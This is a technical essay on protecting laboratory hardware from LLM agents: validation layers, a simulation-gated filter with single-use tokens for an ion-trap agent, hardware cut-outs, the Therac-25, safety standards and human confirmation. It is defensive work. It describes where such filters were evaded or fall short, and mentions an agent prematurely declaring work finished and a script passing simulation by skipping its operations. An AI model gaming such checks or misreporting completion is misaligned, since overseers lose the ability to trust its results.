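A facility-wide file suits machine limits, which rarely change, but process limits depend on the material. If the chemist replaces the ethanol with diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C, the 70 °C limit becomes too high, but nothing in the file shows this. One remedy is to store each process limit with its material and the name of the person who set it, and to refuse all heating until someone confirms what the vessel holds.

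The code that checks the limits is easy to test. Tests of the 70 °C rule would try 69.9, 70 and 70.1, a missing value, text and NaN. Tests of the feed rule would repeat this just below and just above 60 °C. Dos Reis and Dravid run 120 automatic tests in about 18 seconds without a microscope, and 22 of those tests cover parameter validation. Such tests show that the software enforces the number in the file, but not whether that number is right.

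A test should also include commands that ought to pass, because staff will be tempted to loosen or bypass a layer that keeps blocking normal work. Penkov and colleagues cite the trapped-ion system mentioned earlier. Its developers tested their own filter with 1,932 attack scripts and 631 legitimate calibration scripts. The filter approved all 631 legitimate scripts, but the attacks showed that its static stage, which inspects code without running it, could be evaded. A laboratory without such a collection can replay its old recipes and check which ones the layer refuses.

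Rules of this kind also ignore how the machine will respond over time. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such checks are predictable and need little computation but "do not see dynamics". A simulation can catch these effects but needs more computation. The controller might overshoot a setpoint of 70 °C by 3 °C before it settles. Heating water in the vessel and measuring it with a separate thermometer would reveal this, and the setpoint limit would then have to be 67 °C to keep the temperature from exceeding 70 °C.

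Some errors appear only on the real machine. While preparing notes for the agent, Penkov found that the labels for the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped in the configuration file. The emulator, a software copy of the machine for testing recipes, used the same file, so every recipe had worked there but would have let the wrong gas into the real chamber.

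## Simulating a command and tying approval to its contents

Anthropic suggests having an agent write a whole program for long or fast tasks. Checking single values is not enough in that case, because the values that reach the machine may not appear in the program's text.

Suppose a program for the ethanol vessel starts from a setpoint of 20 °C and raises it by 5 °C a minute, twelve times. The text contains a 5 and a 12, but the setpoint ends at 80 °C, ten degrees above the process limit. A program can also replay a sequence that an earlier program stored, in which case its text contains only the sequence's name. It can also calculate a dose from a concentration it measures while running.

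A validation layer in the driver would still refuse the eleventh step, to 75 °C, but only after the vessel had been heating for about ten minutes. The refusal would also stop the program halfway, perhaps with the feed pump running. On faster machines, the layer could not check commands in time. Trapped-ion experiments, for example, hold single charged atoms in electric fields and control them with lasers and radio signals timed to the nanosecond. The control program runs on a dedicated controller, so any check on the host computer must happen before the program starts.

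### One script on its way to the ion trap

A team from Duke University and the University of Maryland built such a check and described it in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*. Their agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote its own scripts for ARTIQ, an open-source control system for quantum experiments. One of its tasks was to find the laser frequency at which a calcium ion absorbs light. A script for this steps through a range of frequencies and, at each one, switches the laser on briefly and then counts photons from the ion. It reaches the hardware in eight stages:

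1. Submission: the agent sends the script to the filter, the only program it can connect to.
2. Syntax screen: the filter breaks the script into its grammatical parts and refuses it if any part matches a list of forbidden operations, such as running commands on the host computer.
3. Isolated simulation: a separate computer runs the script with software models in place of the real devices.
4. Trace: the simulation produces a line-by-line record of every operation the script would perform on the hardware, including each frequency, signal strength, voltage and on-off pulse. A loop over 100 frequencies becomes 100 settings in the trace.
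5. Comparison with bounds: the filter compares each operation with the limits that the operator has set for that particular device. One value outside them blocks the whole script.
6. Authorization token: if everything passes, the filter issues a digital permit, without which it forwards nothing. The token is good for one use of one call with exactly these contents.
7. Execution: the filter uses up the token and passes the script to ARTIQ, which runs it and returns the results to the agent.
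8. Audit log: the system writes every call and every decision to a log that accepts new entries but no changes.

Because the token matches the command's contents, the command cannot change between the check and the run. If the agent alters one frequency after the simulation, the token no longer matches, and the new version has to go through the whole process.

Riesebos and Brown described the simulator in *Functional Simulation of Real-Time Quantum Control Software* (2022), before the agent existed. They built it so that people could test control software without the hardware, and replaced each device driver with a simple model that records every command and its time. Because the simulator skips waiting times, it ran a set of common experiments 6.9 times faster than the hardware on average. It cannot reliably predict timing failures, in which a program falls behind and issues a command for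 a moment that has already passed.

### Operations for a person, and devices out of reach

For some operations, only a human operator can issue the token. These include actions with irreversible consequences, such as switching off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases all the ions. They also include calls to instruments that the simulator does not model, such as the waveform generator that the agent used to cancel magnetic noise from the power line. If the simulation produces no usable result, for example because its computer is down, the filter blocks the script and refers it to the operator.

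An operator's token can allow a set number of repeat runs and stays valid across sessions until someone revokes it, so it is less restrictive than an automatic token. It is also only as reliable as the information the operator had when approving the call.

The team blocked the agent from operating two devices. One is a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber. The valve's operations appear in the trace, and the filter rejects any script that contains them. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply that the agent has no interface to, so it is better protected than the valve because its safety does not depend on the filter working.

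### Testing the filter

The team attacked its own filter with 1,932 scripts, some written by a language model and some by hand, and ran about 250 more tests on internal parts such as token handling. The team predicted each script's outcome and compared it with what the filter did. The tests used the live control hardware at Maryland, but no trapped ions.

Of the 1,932 scripts, 631 were ordinary calibration scripts, and the filter passed all of them. It also blocked every intended action beyond a configured limit, whether the script set the value directly, gave it in the machine's own units, stored it in a recorded pulse sequence or built it up over a loop. A search of the script's text could easily miss the last two. Every attempt to use a token twice or for a different call failed, and approvals did not carry over to modified scripts.

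Some scripts written to evade the filter passed, because the syntax screen cannot recognise every forbidden operation, the simulator does not reproduce every device feature, and one software route is still not reviewed. *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, a summary by the Maryland laboratory QLab, states that the filter blocked every unsafe or disallowed request, which is more than the test supports. The team plans to replace its list of forbidden operations with a list of permitted ones, so that the filter blocks unfamiliar code by default.

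If the 631 calibration scripts were a random sample of the laboratory's future work, the rate of false refusals would very probably be below 0.5%. But the filter was designed for this kind of script, and none of the 631 changes what it does in response to a measurement. The filter is meant to refuse scripts that do, even legitimate ones.

The protection also depends on the operator's configuration. If several laser channels feed one beam, each can stay within its own limit while their combined power is too high, unless the operator has set a limit on the total. The paper is inconsistent about calls to devices that the operator has not listed. According to its description of the filter, these calls go to a person, but according to its list of limitations, they are out of scope and pass through. Anyone who copies the design should make sure that the software blocks these calls.

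### Programs that depend on a measurement

The simulator has no ion to measure, so it substitutes a photon count of zero for every measurement. The trace therefore shows only what the script would do after a count of zero.

A program for the ethanol vessel might read the liquid level, pump in 20 mL if the level is low, and otherwise set the heater to 90 °C. If the simulated sensor always reports a low level, the trace includes the harmless 20 mL dose but not the 90 °C heater setting.

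Simulating both paths would expose the error here, but each further yes-or-no measurement can double the number of paths, so n measurements can produce up to 2ⁿ. That is 1,024 paths for ten measurements and over a million for twenty. The ion experiments typically repeat a measurement 100 times at each setting. If every result could change the next step, there would be up to 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. A program that repeats a step until a measurement gives the desired result has no fixed number of paths.

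The Duke and Maryland team therefore vouches only for scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on measurements, and the syntax screen rejects the exceptions it can recognise. The agent can still respond to results between scripts. It runs a fixed scan, reads the data and writes a new script, which goes through the full check. After ten yes-or-no decisions, the filter has checked the eleven scripts that ran instead of 1,024 possible paths. Responding only between scripts rules out experiments that must react within microseconds. For a slow device like the vessel, a validation layer can check each command as the program sends it, whichever path the program takes, but it may then reject a command when the program is already partway through.

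### Approvals that outlive their conditions

When a script passes, the filter stores a fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from its exact contents. If the agent later submits an identical script, the filter issues a new token without running the simulation again, even if the limits have changed since the script passed.

Suppose the vessel's limit is 70 °C on Monday, and a program that heats it to 65 °C passes. On Tuesday the chemist replaces the ethanol with diethyl ether and lowers the limit to 30 °C. The agent submits Monday's program again, the filter finds the stored approval, and the heater goes to 65 °C, about 30 degrees above the ether's boiling point.

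In the trapped-ion system, the operator has to cancel stored approvals by hand after tightening a limit, because the filter does not detect the change. The team decided that simulating every stored script again after each change would be too much work during routine tuning. Calculating the fingerprint from both the script and the limits would require fewer simulations. Any change to the limits would then cancel the old approvals, and only scripts that the agent submitted again would need a new simulation. The fingerprint should also cover any recipe file that the program reads, since changing 65 to 95 in that file leaves the program unchanged.

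An approval can also become outdated if the machine's state changes. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, ties a user's confirmation to the exact proposal and to a numbered version of the recorded state, and accepts that confirmation only once. A chemist's approval of a 20 mL dose would lapse if another program pumped liquid into the vessel first, but not if a colleague added liquid by hand, because the recorded state would not change.

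Single-use tokens do not prevent a repeated action if the software will issue another token for the same command. If the software has stored the approval for a 50 mL dose, an agent that resends the command after a lost reply gets a new token, and the pump runs again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) distinguishes an authorization from the tokens that represent it, and keeps a lasting record of which authorizations the agent has used. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a permit for one exact call counts as used even if the tool fails. The agent needs a new approval before it can retry, even if the pump never started. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* acknowledges that after a failure with an unclear outcome, software that only controls whether a command may run cannot guarantee that the physical action happened exactly once.

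### Simple dry runs and digital twins

A dry run can be much simpler than the trapped-ion simulation. *Simulation and Error Checking* describes one for Bluesky, software that runs experiments at X-ray facilities. An experiment plan produces a series of messages such as "move the motor to 2", so a short function can list them and compare them with the motor's limits without connecting to hardware. If the motor can travel from −1,000 to 1,000, a scan out to −3,000 raises an error before it starts. This catches out-of-range values hidden in loops, but the function cannot summarise a plan whose steps depend on its own measurements.

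A digital twin is a software copy of the equipment that is kept up to date with the real thing. According to *PRISM* (2026), most digital twins in laboratory automation monitor or document experiments rather than check them beforehand. Google's VERID, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, checks each block of commands before execution by running it on a fresh copy of the laboratory's current state. The simulation tracks liquid volumes, pipette tips, positions and elapsed time. VERID checks the block again against the live state just before execution, which reduces the risk of relying on an approval that is out of date. In supervised runs, the operator's approval applies only to the verified script.

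The collision mentioned earlier, between eight pipette channels and a trough, happened only in this simulation. The eight tips span at least 72.0 mm but the trough is only 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move before anything was lowered.

The table applies the three approaches to invented programs for the ethanol vessel. The middle column assumes a simulator like the one for the ion trap.

| Fault in the program | List of steps with limits | Simulated devices | Digital twin |
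|---|---|---|---|
| A loop raises the setpoint to 80 °C | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A 50 mL dose goes into a vessel that an earlier program nearly filled | Missed | Missed | Caught if the recorded volume is right |
| The program sets 90 °C after one result of a measurement but not the other | Program cannot be listed | Caught only if the simulated result leads there | Caught only if the simulated result leads there |
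| The feed reacts with the contents and heats them past 70 °C | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the twin models the reaction |

### What a simulation cannot show

A filter of this kind cannot catch a script that stays within every hardware limit but is a pointless experiment. While working on the magnetic noise, the Duke agent fitted its data with the wrong kind of decay curve and repeatedly declared the work finished too early. Neither mistake exceeded a hardware limit, and the operator had to redirect the agent. When the team later asked the same model only the question about the decay curve, it answered correctly.

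Simulations also leave out some physics. The trapped-ion simulator does not model how light acts on the ions. *EnvTrace* (2025) uses a simulated X-ray beamline that can run the real control code unchanged, but the simulation does not reproduce exactly how the temperature changes during a ramp. In the vessel, those changes determine whether the ethanol overshoots its setpoint.

VERID's virtual runs did not catch two faulty procedures for handling dye. In one, the pipette tips were at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, so each transfer carried over nearly 70% of the dye instead of 50%. In the other, dye clinging to the inside of the tips added about 5 µL to a later transfer, an excess of 41%. An operator saw the dye layering on video, and the agent identified the clinging dye as the cause of the excess through further experiments. The liquids were water and food colouring,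 but the same errors with a reactive chemical could be dangerous.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys how agent-written programs perform outside simulation. In one study, robot programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In another, tests on recorded data suggested that a controller for robotic endoscopy would work, but it failed all 16 physical attempts, each ending in an emergency stop.

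Li and colleagues also describe a script for a liquid-handling robot that ran without errors in the manufacturer's simulator because it skipped the operations it was supposed to perform. This is a particular risk when an agent keeps revising a program until it passes the simulation. If a filter is only meant to protect hardware, it can safely pass a script that does nothing, but a chemist who relies on the result loses the experiment.

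Many instruments have no simulator. *LabCompiler* (2026), which turns written protocols into steps for people and machines, labels a program for such a device "contract-validated", meaning it meets the device's stated requirements. It uses "simulator-validated" only for programs that have also passed a simulation, so a person deciding whether to run a program can tell how thoroughly it has been checked.

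## Protection that works when the agent and its checks fail

A validation layer and a simulation both depend on limits that someone entered, so one wrong entry can let a dangerous command through both. The ethanol vessel therefore needs a way to stop the heating that doesn't rely on the agent, the limits file or the heater's controller. Engineers apply the same principle to other dangerous machines, where the last protection must not depend on the system it protects against.

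Some protections are physical properties of the equipment. A feed bottle that holds 100 mL cannot overfill a vessel with room for 150 mL, whatever the pump's software does. A steel block at the end of a rail stops a motor that has run past its travel limit.

Other protections have to detect something and act. The British safety regulator HSE distinguishes interlocks, which prevent a dangerous action, from trips, which respond once a process has left its safe range. An interlock switch keeps the heater off while the vessel's lid is open and lets it run once someone closes the lid. A trip brings the machine to a safe state and should normally keep it there until someone resets it. Many engineers call both interlocks.

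### A cut-out for the ethanol vessel

A cut-out is a device that disconnects the heater at a fixed temperature. The vessel's cut-out has its own probe in the liquid and its own relay in the heater's power cable. It has no network connection, so no tool call can change its setting.

The ethanol keeps warming briefly after the trip, because the relay takes a moment to open and the heating element is still hot. If it warms at the full rate r of 0.5 °C per second for a time t of 4 seconds, a cut-out set to 75 °C gives a peak of

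T(peak) = T(trip) + r × t = 75 + 0.5 × 4 = 77 °C.

A peak of 77 °C is one degree below ethanol's boiling point. If the probe reads 1 °C too low, the heater stays on until the ethanol is at 76 °C, and the peak is 78 °C, which is the boiling point.

A lower cut-out setting leaves more room for error but may interrupt normal work. In the earlier example, the controller overshot a setpoint of 70 °C by 3 °C, so the vessel could reach 73 °C without any fault. If the probe may be off by 1 °C, the cut-out would have to be above 74 °C to avoid false trips and below 75 °C to avoid boiling. Lowering the highest permitted setpoint to 67 °C widens that range to between 71 and 75 °C. A smaller heater that warmed the ethanol at 0.1 °C per second would also help, because the temperature would rise by only 0.4 °C after the trip.

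The cut-out should keep the heater disconnected until a person has found the cause and reset the cut-out at the vessel. The agent should have no command for resetting it. If the cut-out reset itself while the controller still had a setpoint of 90 °C, it would reconnect the heater as soon as the vessel cooled, and the ethanol would repeatedly return to 77 °C.

A cut-out can also fail without anyone noticing, for example when its relay contacts weld together. A standard approximation for the chance that it fails when needed is λτ/2, where λ is the rate of such hidden failures and τ is the time between tests. If hidden failures occur once in 50 years on average, a yearly test gives a chance of 1 in 100, and a test every five weeks gives about 1 in 1,000. HSE advises testing the whole chain from sensor to switch, and notes that the part that acts, here the relay, is often the least reliable.

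### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than in electron mode at a metal target, and a filter then weakened and evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire while the turntable was in the wrong position, with no filter between it and the patient.

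The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that guarded against such errors. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software for much of that protection. The same program positioned the turntable, checked its position and switched on the beam.

At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the key to proceed, as was usual, and the same thing happened until the machine had paused five times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment. The machine's dose sensors were also unreliable in an accident, because a concentrated beam saturated them and made them indicate a low dose. A safety sensor has to work in accident conditions, which may be far outside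 the normal range.

AECL suspected a faulty switch on the turntable but could not reproduce the fault. A consultant for the clinic recommended a separate device to verify the turntable's position, and in November 1985 the Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to install one. AECL did not do so then, and four of the six overdoses came after the request. A position check alone might not have prevented all four. In 1987 AECL added a position check and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of dangerous strength. That circuit responds to the radiation itself, so Leveson and Turner credit it with protecting against a wide range of hardware and software faults.

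The best evidence for independent interlocks comes from comparing the Therac-25 with the older Therac-20. The Therac-20 contained the software error behind two of the overdoses, but Leveson and Turner found that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, and no patient was injured. They also warn against blaming software alone, since AECL was slow to investigate reports from hospitals and repeatedly assumed that it had found the cause. Still, they advise engineers to keep the standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control. In *The Therac-25*, published in 2017, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A laboratory that removes a cut-out because its validation layer already checks the temperature would, like AECL, be relying on software in place of a hardware interlock.

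### Separating control from safety

Two international standards turn this lesson into design rules. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general and is a basic safety publication (IEC, 2010). IEC 61511 applies to plants that process materials such as chemicals. It distinguishes the basic process control system, which runs the plant, from the safety instrumented system, which consists of the sensors, logic and switches or valves that bring the plant to a safe state. For the ethanol vessel, the heater's controller would be part of the control system, and the cut-out would be the safety instrumented system.

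IEC (2003) requires the control system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system, unless the control system also meets the standard. The two may share a sensor or valve under certain conditions. If a failure of the shared part would both cause the hazard and disable the protection, the designers must show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. The standard also normally requires a manual stop, such as a push button, that works without the safety system's logic. A 2016 edition replaced the 2003 edition described here, and BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version of the 2016 edition.

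In practice, plants separate the two systems to different degrees. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance for companies that buy such systems, describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What control and safety share |
|---|---|
| Air-gapped | No controllers, networks or engineering software |
| Interfaced | A simple data link |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes the workstation on which engineers program both |
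| Common | The controller, in which both programs may run on the same processor |

The Association's guidance predates language-model agents, but the part that matters most for them concerns the shared workstation, where access controls normally prevent accidental changes to the safety program. If an engineer gives a coding agent a login that can edit both the control and safety programs, the agent can change the protection along with the process. The Association also recommends separate documents and test procedures for the two systems, and preferably separate teams. By the same reasoning, a plant should not let one agent write both programs, because it could build the same misunderstanding into each.

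The protection has to be separate all the way to the final switch. If a heater's "off" signal passes through a programmable power controller on the same network as everything else, a fault in that controller could block the cut-out. HSE advises that a trip signal should normally act directly on the final contactor, the heavy-duty switch that supplies the power. In guidance that cites sources from the 1990s, HSE also describes using "learning" systems for direct process control as novel and in need of a proper risk assessment.

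### Lightfall's agent and the safety system

The agent on the Lightfall platform is not part of the safety system. In Pandolfi and colleagues' design, motor controllers and the software directly above them enforce travel limits and check commands, while independent hardware controls radiation and access to the experimental enclosures. Both layers reject unsafe commands, whether they come from the agent, a scientist or another program.

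The agent also must ask the operator before it moves a motor beyond a set distance or aborts and resets a scan. Pandolfi and colleagues describe these confirmations as a way to reduce mistakes, not as a primary safety mechanism. If the operator approves a bad move out of habit, the motor's own limits should still stop it.

Of the two lower layers, the radiation interlocks are more independent and offer stronger protection. A limit in a motor controller may be a software setting, so a facility that copies the design should make sure that the agent cannot change it. The interlocks cover only the hazards they were designed for, and would not prevent an agent from overheating a sample.

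In a May 2026 Lightfall session, a scientist asked the agent to write a control panel for moving samples between two vacuum chambers. The agent put an emergency-stop control at the top of the panel. It also matched one motor name to the wrong device without flagging any doubt, and the scientist had to correct it. A stop button in such a panel is convenient, but it could contain the same kind of error and works only if the software is working, so the laboratory still needs a physical button that cuts the power directly.

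An emergency stop also works only if someone presses it in time. The ethanol can go from its process limit to boiling in 16 seconds, so a chemist in the next room would probably be too late.

### Run-time assurance

A cut-out normally ends the task. Run-time assurance intervenes earlier and can let the work continue. A complex controller runs the machine under normal conditions while a monitor compares the machine's state with a boundary. When the state nears the boundary, the monitor transfers control to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. The complex controller can then be a language model that nobody can verify, as long as it cannot bypass the monitor.

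Suppose the agent sets the heater's power directly, and the backup controller switches the heater off. The monitor takes a reading every 10 seconds. The vessel can warm by 5 °C between readings and by another 2 °C after the heater goes off. To stay within the process limit of 70 °C, the backup has to take over at any reading above 70 − 5 − 2 = 63 °C. With a reading every second, it could wait until 67.5 °C. The monitor should return control only after the vessel has cooled well below the threshold, or the agent and the backup will keep alternating. It should also inform the agent of the takeover.

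A barrier condition is a more gradual method. It limits how much of the remaining safety margin the machine may use up in one step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

Here h is the margin, which is positive inside the safe region, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. "Now" means the machine's present state and "next" means its state one step later. γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one step may use up. For the vessel, h is 70 °C minus the temperature. The values in the table are for 10-second steps and γ = 0.2, and leave out the delay in the heater.

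| Temperature now | h(now) | Smallest h(next) allowed | Largest rise allowed | Heater power allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 30 | 24 | 6 °C | 100%, which gives 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 20 | 16 | 4 °C | 80% |
| 60 °C | 10 | 8 | 2 °C | 40% |
| 69 °C | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 °C | 4% |

If the agent requests more power than the table allows, the software reduces it to the permitted level. Because each step leaves at least 80% of the margin, the temperature approaches 70 °C but never passes it. The larger γ is, the closer the vessel can get to the limit before its heating must slow.

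The guarantee depends on predicting the next state correctly. Suppose the feed reacts with the contents and adds 1 °C every 10 seconds, but the software doesn't account for this. At 69 °C it allows the heater to add 0.2 °C, but the temperature rises by 1.2 °C and passes the limit. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, note more generally that the guarantees of barrier methods weaken when assumptions about the surroundings are wrong. Run-time assurance therefore doesn't replace the cut-out, which measures the temperature instead of predicting it.

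Bensalem and colleagues go further and argue that no single check can make an agent safe. A system can check whether a request is permitted before it examines the surroundings, but it needs sensor readings to check whether the surroundings are suitable, and it can check whether a movement stays safe only while the movement is happening. This is a good reason to check at several stages, but less clearly a reason for exactly three separate layers, since one program could run all three checks in turn. The paper treats that as rebuilding the same structure inside one component.

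### How much a second layer adds

Suppose the agent sends 1,000 commands a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them would overheat the ethanol. The validation layer misses 1 in 100 of these dangerous commands, and the cut-out fails 1 time in 1,000. The expected number of accidents per day is

1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

That is one accident in a million days, or about 2,700 years. The numbers are invented, but the larger problem is that multiplying them is valid only if the cut-out is no more likely to fail when the validation layer has missed something.

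That assumption fails when one error defeats both protections. Suppose a technician mistakenly believes that the vessel holds a high-boiling solvent, enters 170 °C in the limits file and sets the cut-out to 175 °C. Both protections then work as designed, but neither stops a command for 90 °C. If all the dangerous commands are below 170 °C, there will be an accident every ten days until someone corrects the settings.

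| Protection | Expected accidents per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Validation layer only | 0.001 | 1,000 days |
| Validation layer and independent cut-out | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 days |
| The same, but both have the wrong limit on 1 day in 1,000 | 0.000101 | About 9,900 days |
| The same, but both always have the wrong limit | 0.1 | 10 days |

If the limit is wrong on only one day in a thousand, accidents become about 100 times more frequent. Improving either device then hardly helps. If the validation layer missed 1 dangerous command in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, accidents would still happen about once every 10,000 days.

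Even without a shared limit, the 99% figure for the validation layer may be too high. Software that misses a particular command once will usually miss it every time, so when an agent repeats a faulty recipe, the layer does not have a new 99% chance of stopping it at each attempt. The IEC also allows designers to credit ordinary control software with reducing risk by a factor of at most ten, unless they build it to the requirements for safety systems. If the validation layer counts as ordinary control software and misses 1 in 10 faulty commands, the interval with an independent cut-out falls to 100,000 days.

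Replacing the cut-out with an alarm would be worse. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. With the original validation layer, that gives one accident in 10,000 days.

A very small failure probability usually means that someone has multiplied the probabilities of the failures that are easy to count and omitted the rest. AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability that the Therac-25's computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, but Leveson and Turner found that the analysis apparently left out software errors. After the Hamilton accident, AECL claimed that changes to the turntable switches and their checks had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, although it was not sure what had caused the accident.

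Some bounds hold even if failures are not independent. The three layers that Bensalem and colleagues propose guard against different problems, so all three have to work. If each has a 99% chance of working, the chance that all three work is at least 1 − 3 × 0.01 = 97%. The validation layer and the cut-out guard against the same problem, so only one of them has to work. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, the chance that both fail could be as high as 1 in 1,000, the failure rate of the more reliable one. The interval is then 10,000 days, which is more defensible than a million.

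To justify more than that, the laboratory has to find and remove shared causes. IEC asks designers to consider whether protections are independent, use different methods and are physically separate. For example, it asks whether material that plugs a relief valve could also plug a sensor. For the vessel, one person could enter the process limit from the recipe, and another could set the cut-out from the label on the bottle. If both ask the same agent for the boiling point, they reintroduce a shared cause.

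### Choosing a safe state

A cut-out works well for plain ethanol because the vessel is safe with the heater off, but many machines can still be dangerous after they stop. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US workplace safety agency, warns that a robot arm can drop on a worker if a hydraulic line loses pressure. Springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can also hold energy after the power is off.

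Chemical reactions that release heat are another case. If the feed to a vessel reacts with the contents, cutting all power stops the heater and the pump, but also the stirrer and the cooling. The reaction continues in the liquid already in the vessel and may run away. HSE calls a protection passive if it only isolates the plant or removes power, and active if something has to keep working, such as emergency cooling. Active protections need reliable supplies of electricity or water, and sensors that detect the right failure. A stirrer's shaft can turn at the correct speed after its blades have fallen off, so HSE recommends measuring the torque.

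For this reason, the safe state depends on the task and the moment. The examples in the table are invented.

| Interrupted task | Result of cutting all power | Better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Heating ethanol | The vessel cools | Heater off |
| Feeding a liquid that reacts | Stirring and cooling stop while the reaction continues | Heater and feed off, stirrer and cooling on |
| Carrying an open beaker with a robot arm | The gripper may release the beaker | Lower the beaker onto a clear surface, then stop |

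IEC requires designers to define the safe state for each safety function and to identify states that are safe individually but dangerous together. For example, several vessels may drain into an emergency tank that can hold the contents of only one vessel. Draining one vessel after a single fault is safe, but a power cut that drains them all would overflow the tank.

An agent can also lose its permission mid-task, for instance because a token expires or the chemist cancels the request. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) distinguishes this from a fault. Nothing may be physically wrong, so the fastest stop is not always the best one. But the machine should not finish the job just because finishing would be safe, since a safe action can still be unauthorised. Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers approve exit states in advance. A valve's default position or PackML, a standard set of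 operating states for automated machines, may already provide some of these, but the engineers should check that they cover every stage of the task.

Software can block or limit part of an agent's task and allow the rest. Bensalem and colleagues give the example of a care robot with three rooms to visit. When one room becomes restricted, the software blocks that visit and allows the other two. In a dimly lit corridor, it lowers the robot's speed limit.

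The device's controller should carry out the exit, because the agent may have crashed or may be the reason someone withdrew permission. A stored sequence for the robot arm can lower the beaker without any further tool calls. To handle a crash, the agent can send the controller a regular signal, and the controller can start the exit when the signal stops. The timeout should be short enough that the exit starts before the process becomes dangerous, so one minute is too long if the vessel would reach its limit in 20 seconds.

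The exit should be tested at many points in the task, since a sequence that works with an empty gripper may fail with a full beaker. Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan. The record should include how long the withdrawal took to reach the hardware and who approved the exit. For the ethanol vessel, the first trials could use water. Permission could be withdrawn during heating in some trials, while the pump is running in others, and in the rest after the agent sends a command but before the heater responds.

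## When a person should confirm a command

A cut-out can keep the ethanol from boiling, but cut-outs, validation layers and simulations can't be used to check whether anyone wanted the vessel heated. Human confirmation adds a person's judgement before the device acts. The software holds a command the agent proposes and sends it to the device only if a person approves.

### The case for asking

A chemist in the laboratory can notice things that no sensor reports, such as a colleague reaching towards the vessel or an open bottle of ether beside the heater. The chemist also knows what the work is for, and can reject a setpoint of 65 °C that is within every limit at the vessel but would ruin a product that breaks down at 50 °C. Before the mirror-coating run with no glass plate in the holder, a request to look at the holder would probably have exposed the mistake, whereas a general "proceed?"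 might have changed nothing.

People can also spot a plan that makes no sense even though each step is allowed. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tested an agent that writes procedures for automated laboratories. In one of 35 simulated trials, the agent wrote a procedure that mixed colours without first fetching a beaker. The software draws each procedure as a diagram, so a scientist could notice the missing step before the procedure ran.

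Human confirmation also matters because the person who approved a command can explain it afterwards and answer for it, which a model cannot do. Some laws also require human oversight.

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI scientists*, make the broadest case for putting safeguards before autonomy. They point out that an agent can carry out every step of a synthesis correctly and still produce a toxic gas, which an experienced chemist would often have foreseen. The same action can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so a correct output isn't necessarily safe to act on. Because methods for making such agents safe on their own are still immature, they want experts to supervise agents more closely for now, with autonomous work only in well-understood, lower-risk conditions. They also propose that a committee of experts approve each use of a critical tool.

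This is an argument without an experiment, and it includes no measurement of how often experts catch an agent's mistakes. Models have improved since September 2025, which weakens the point about foreseeing toxic gases. The point about settings is less affected, because even a model with much more chemistry knowledge can't account for someone refilling the vessel unless that information is in its context.

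### The case against asking every time

If a chemist paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to answer a confirmation request, each request costs $2. If an agent sends 1,000 commands a day, confirming every one would take about 33 hours, more than four people could cover in eight-hour shifts. Tang and colleagues concede that more thorough checks slow an agent down and may rule out real-time uses.

Waiting for confirmation can also be dangerous. With the heater at full power, the ethanol may be only seconds from boiling, so a command to switch the heater off should never require approval.

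Frequent requests also make people check each one less carefully. Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". It reports that people sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. A chemist who has approved 200 correct setpoints will probably look less carefully at the next one, and a faulty setpoint within the limits looks much like a correct one. A confirmation step can even weaken other protections if an engineer sets a loose limit, assuming that someone will check every command.

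### A rule for when asking pays

The costs and benefits fit into a short formula. Let p be the chance that a command is harmful, q the chance that the person catches it if it is, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of asking. Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − q) × L, plus the cost c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

p × q × L > c.

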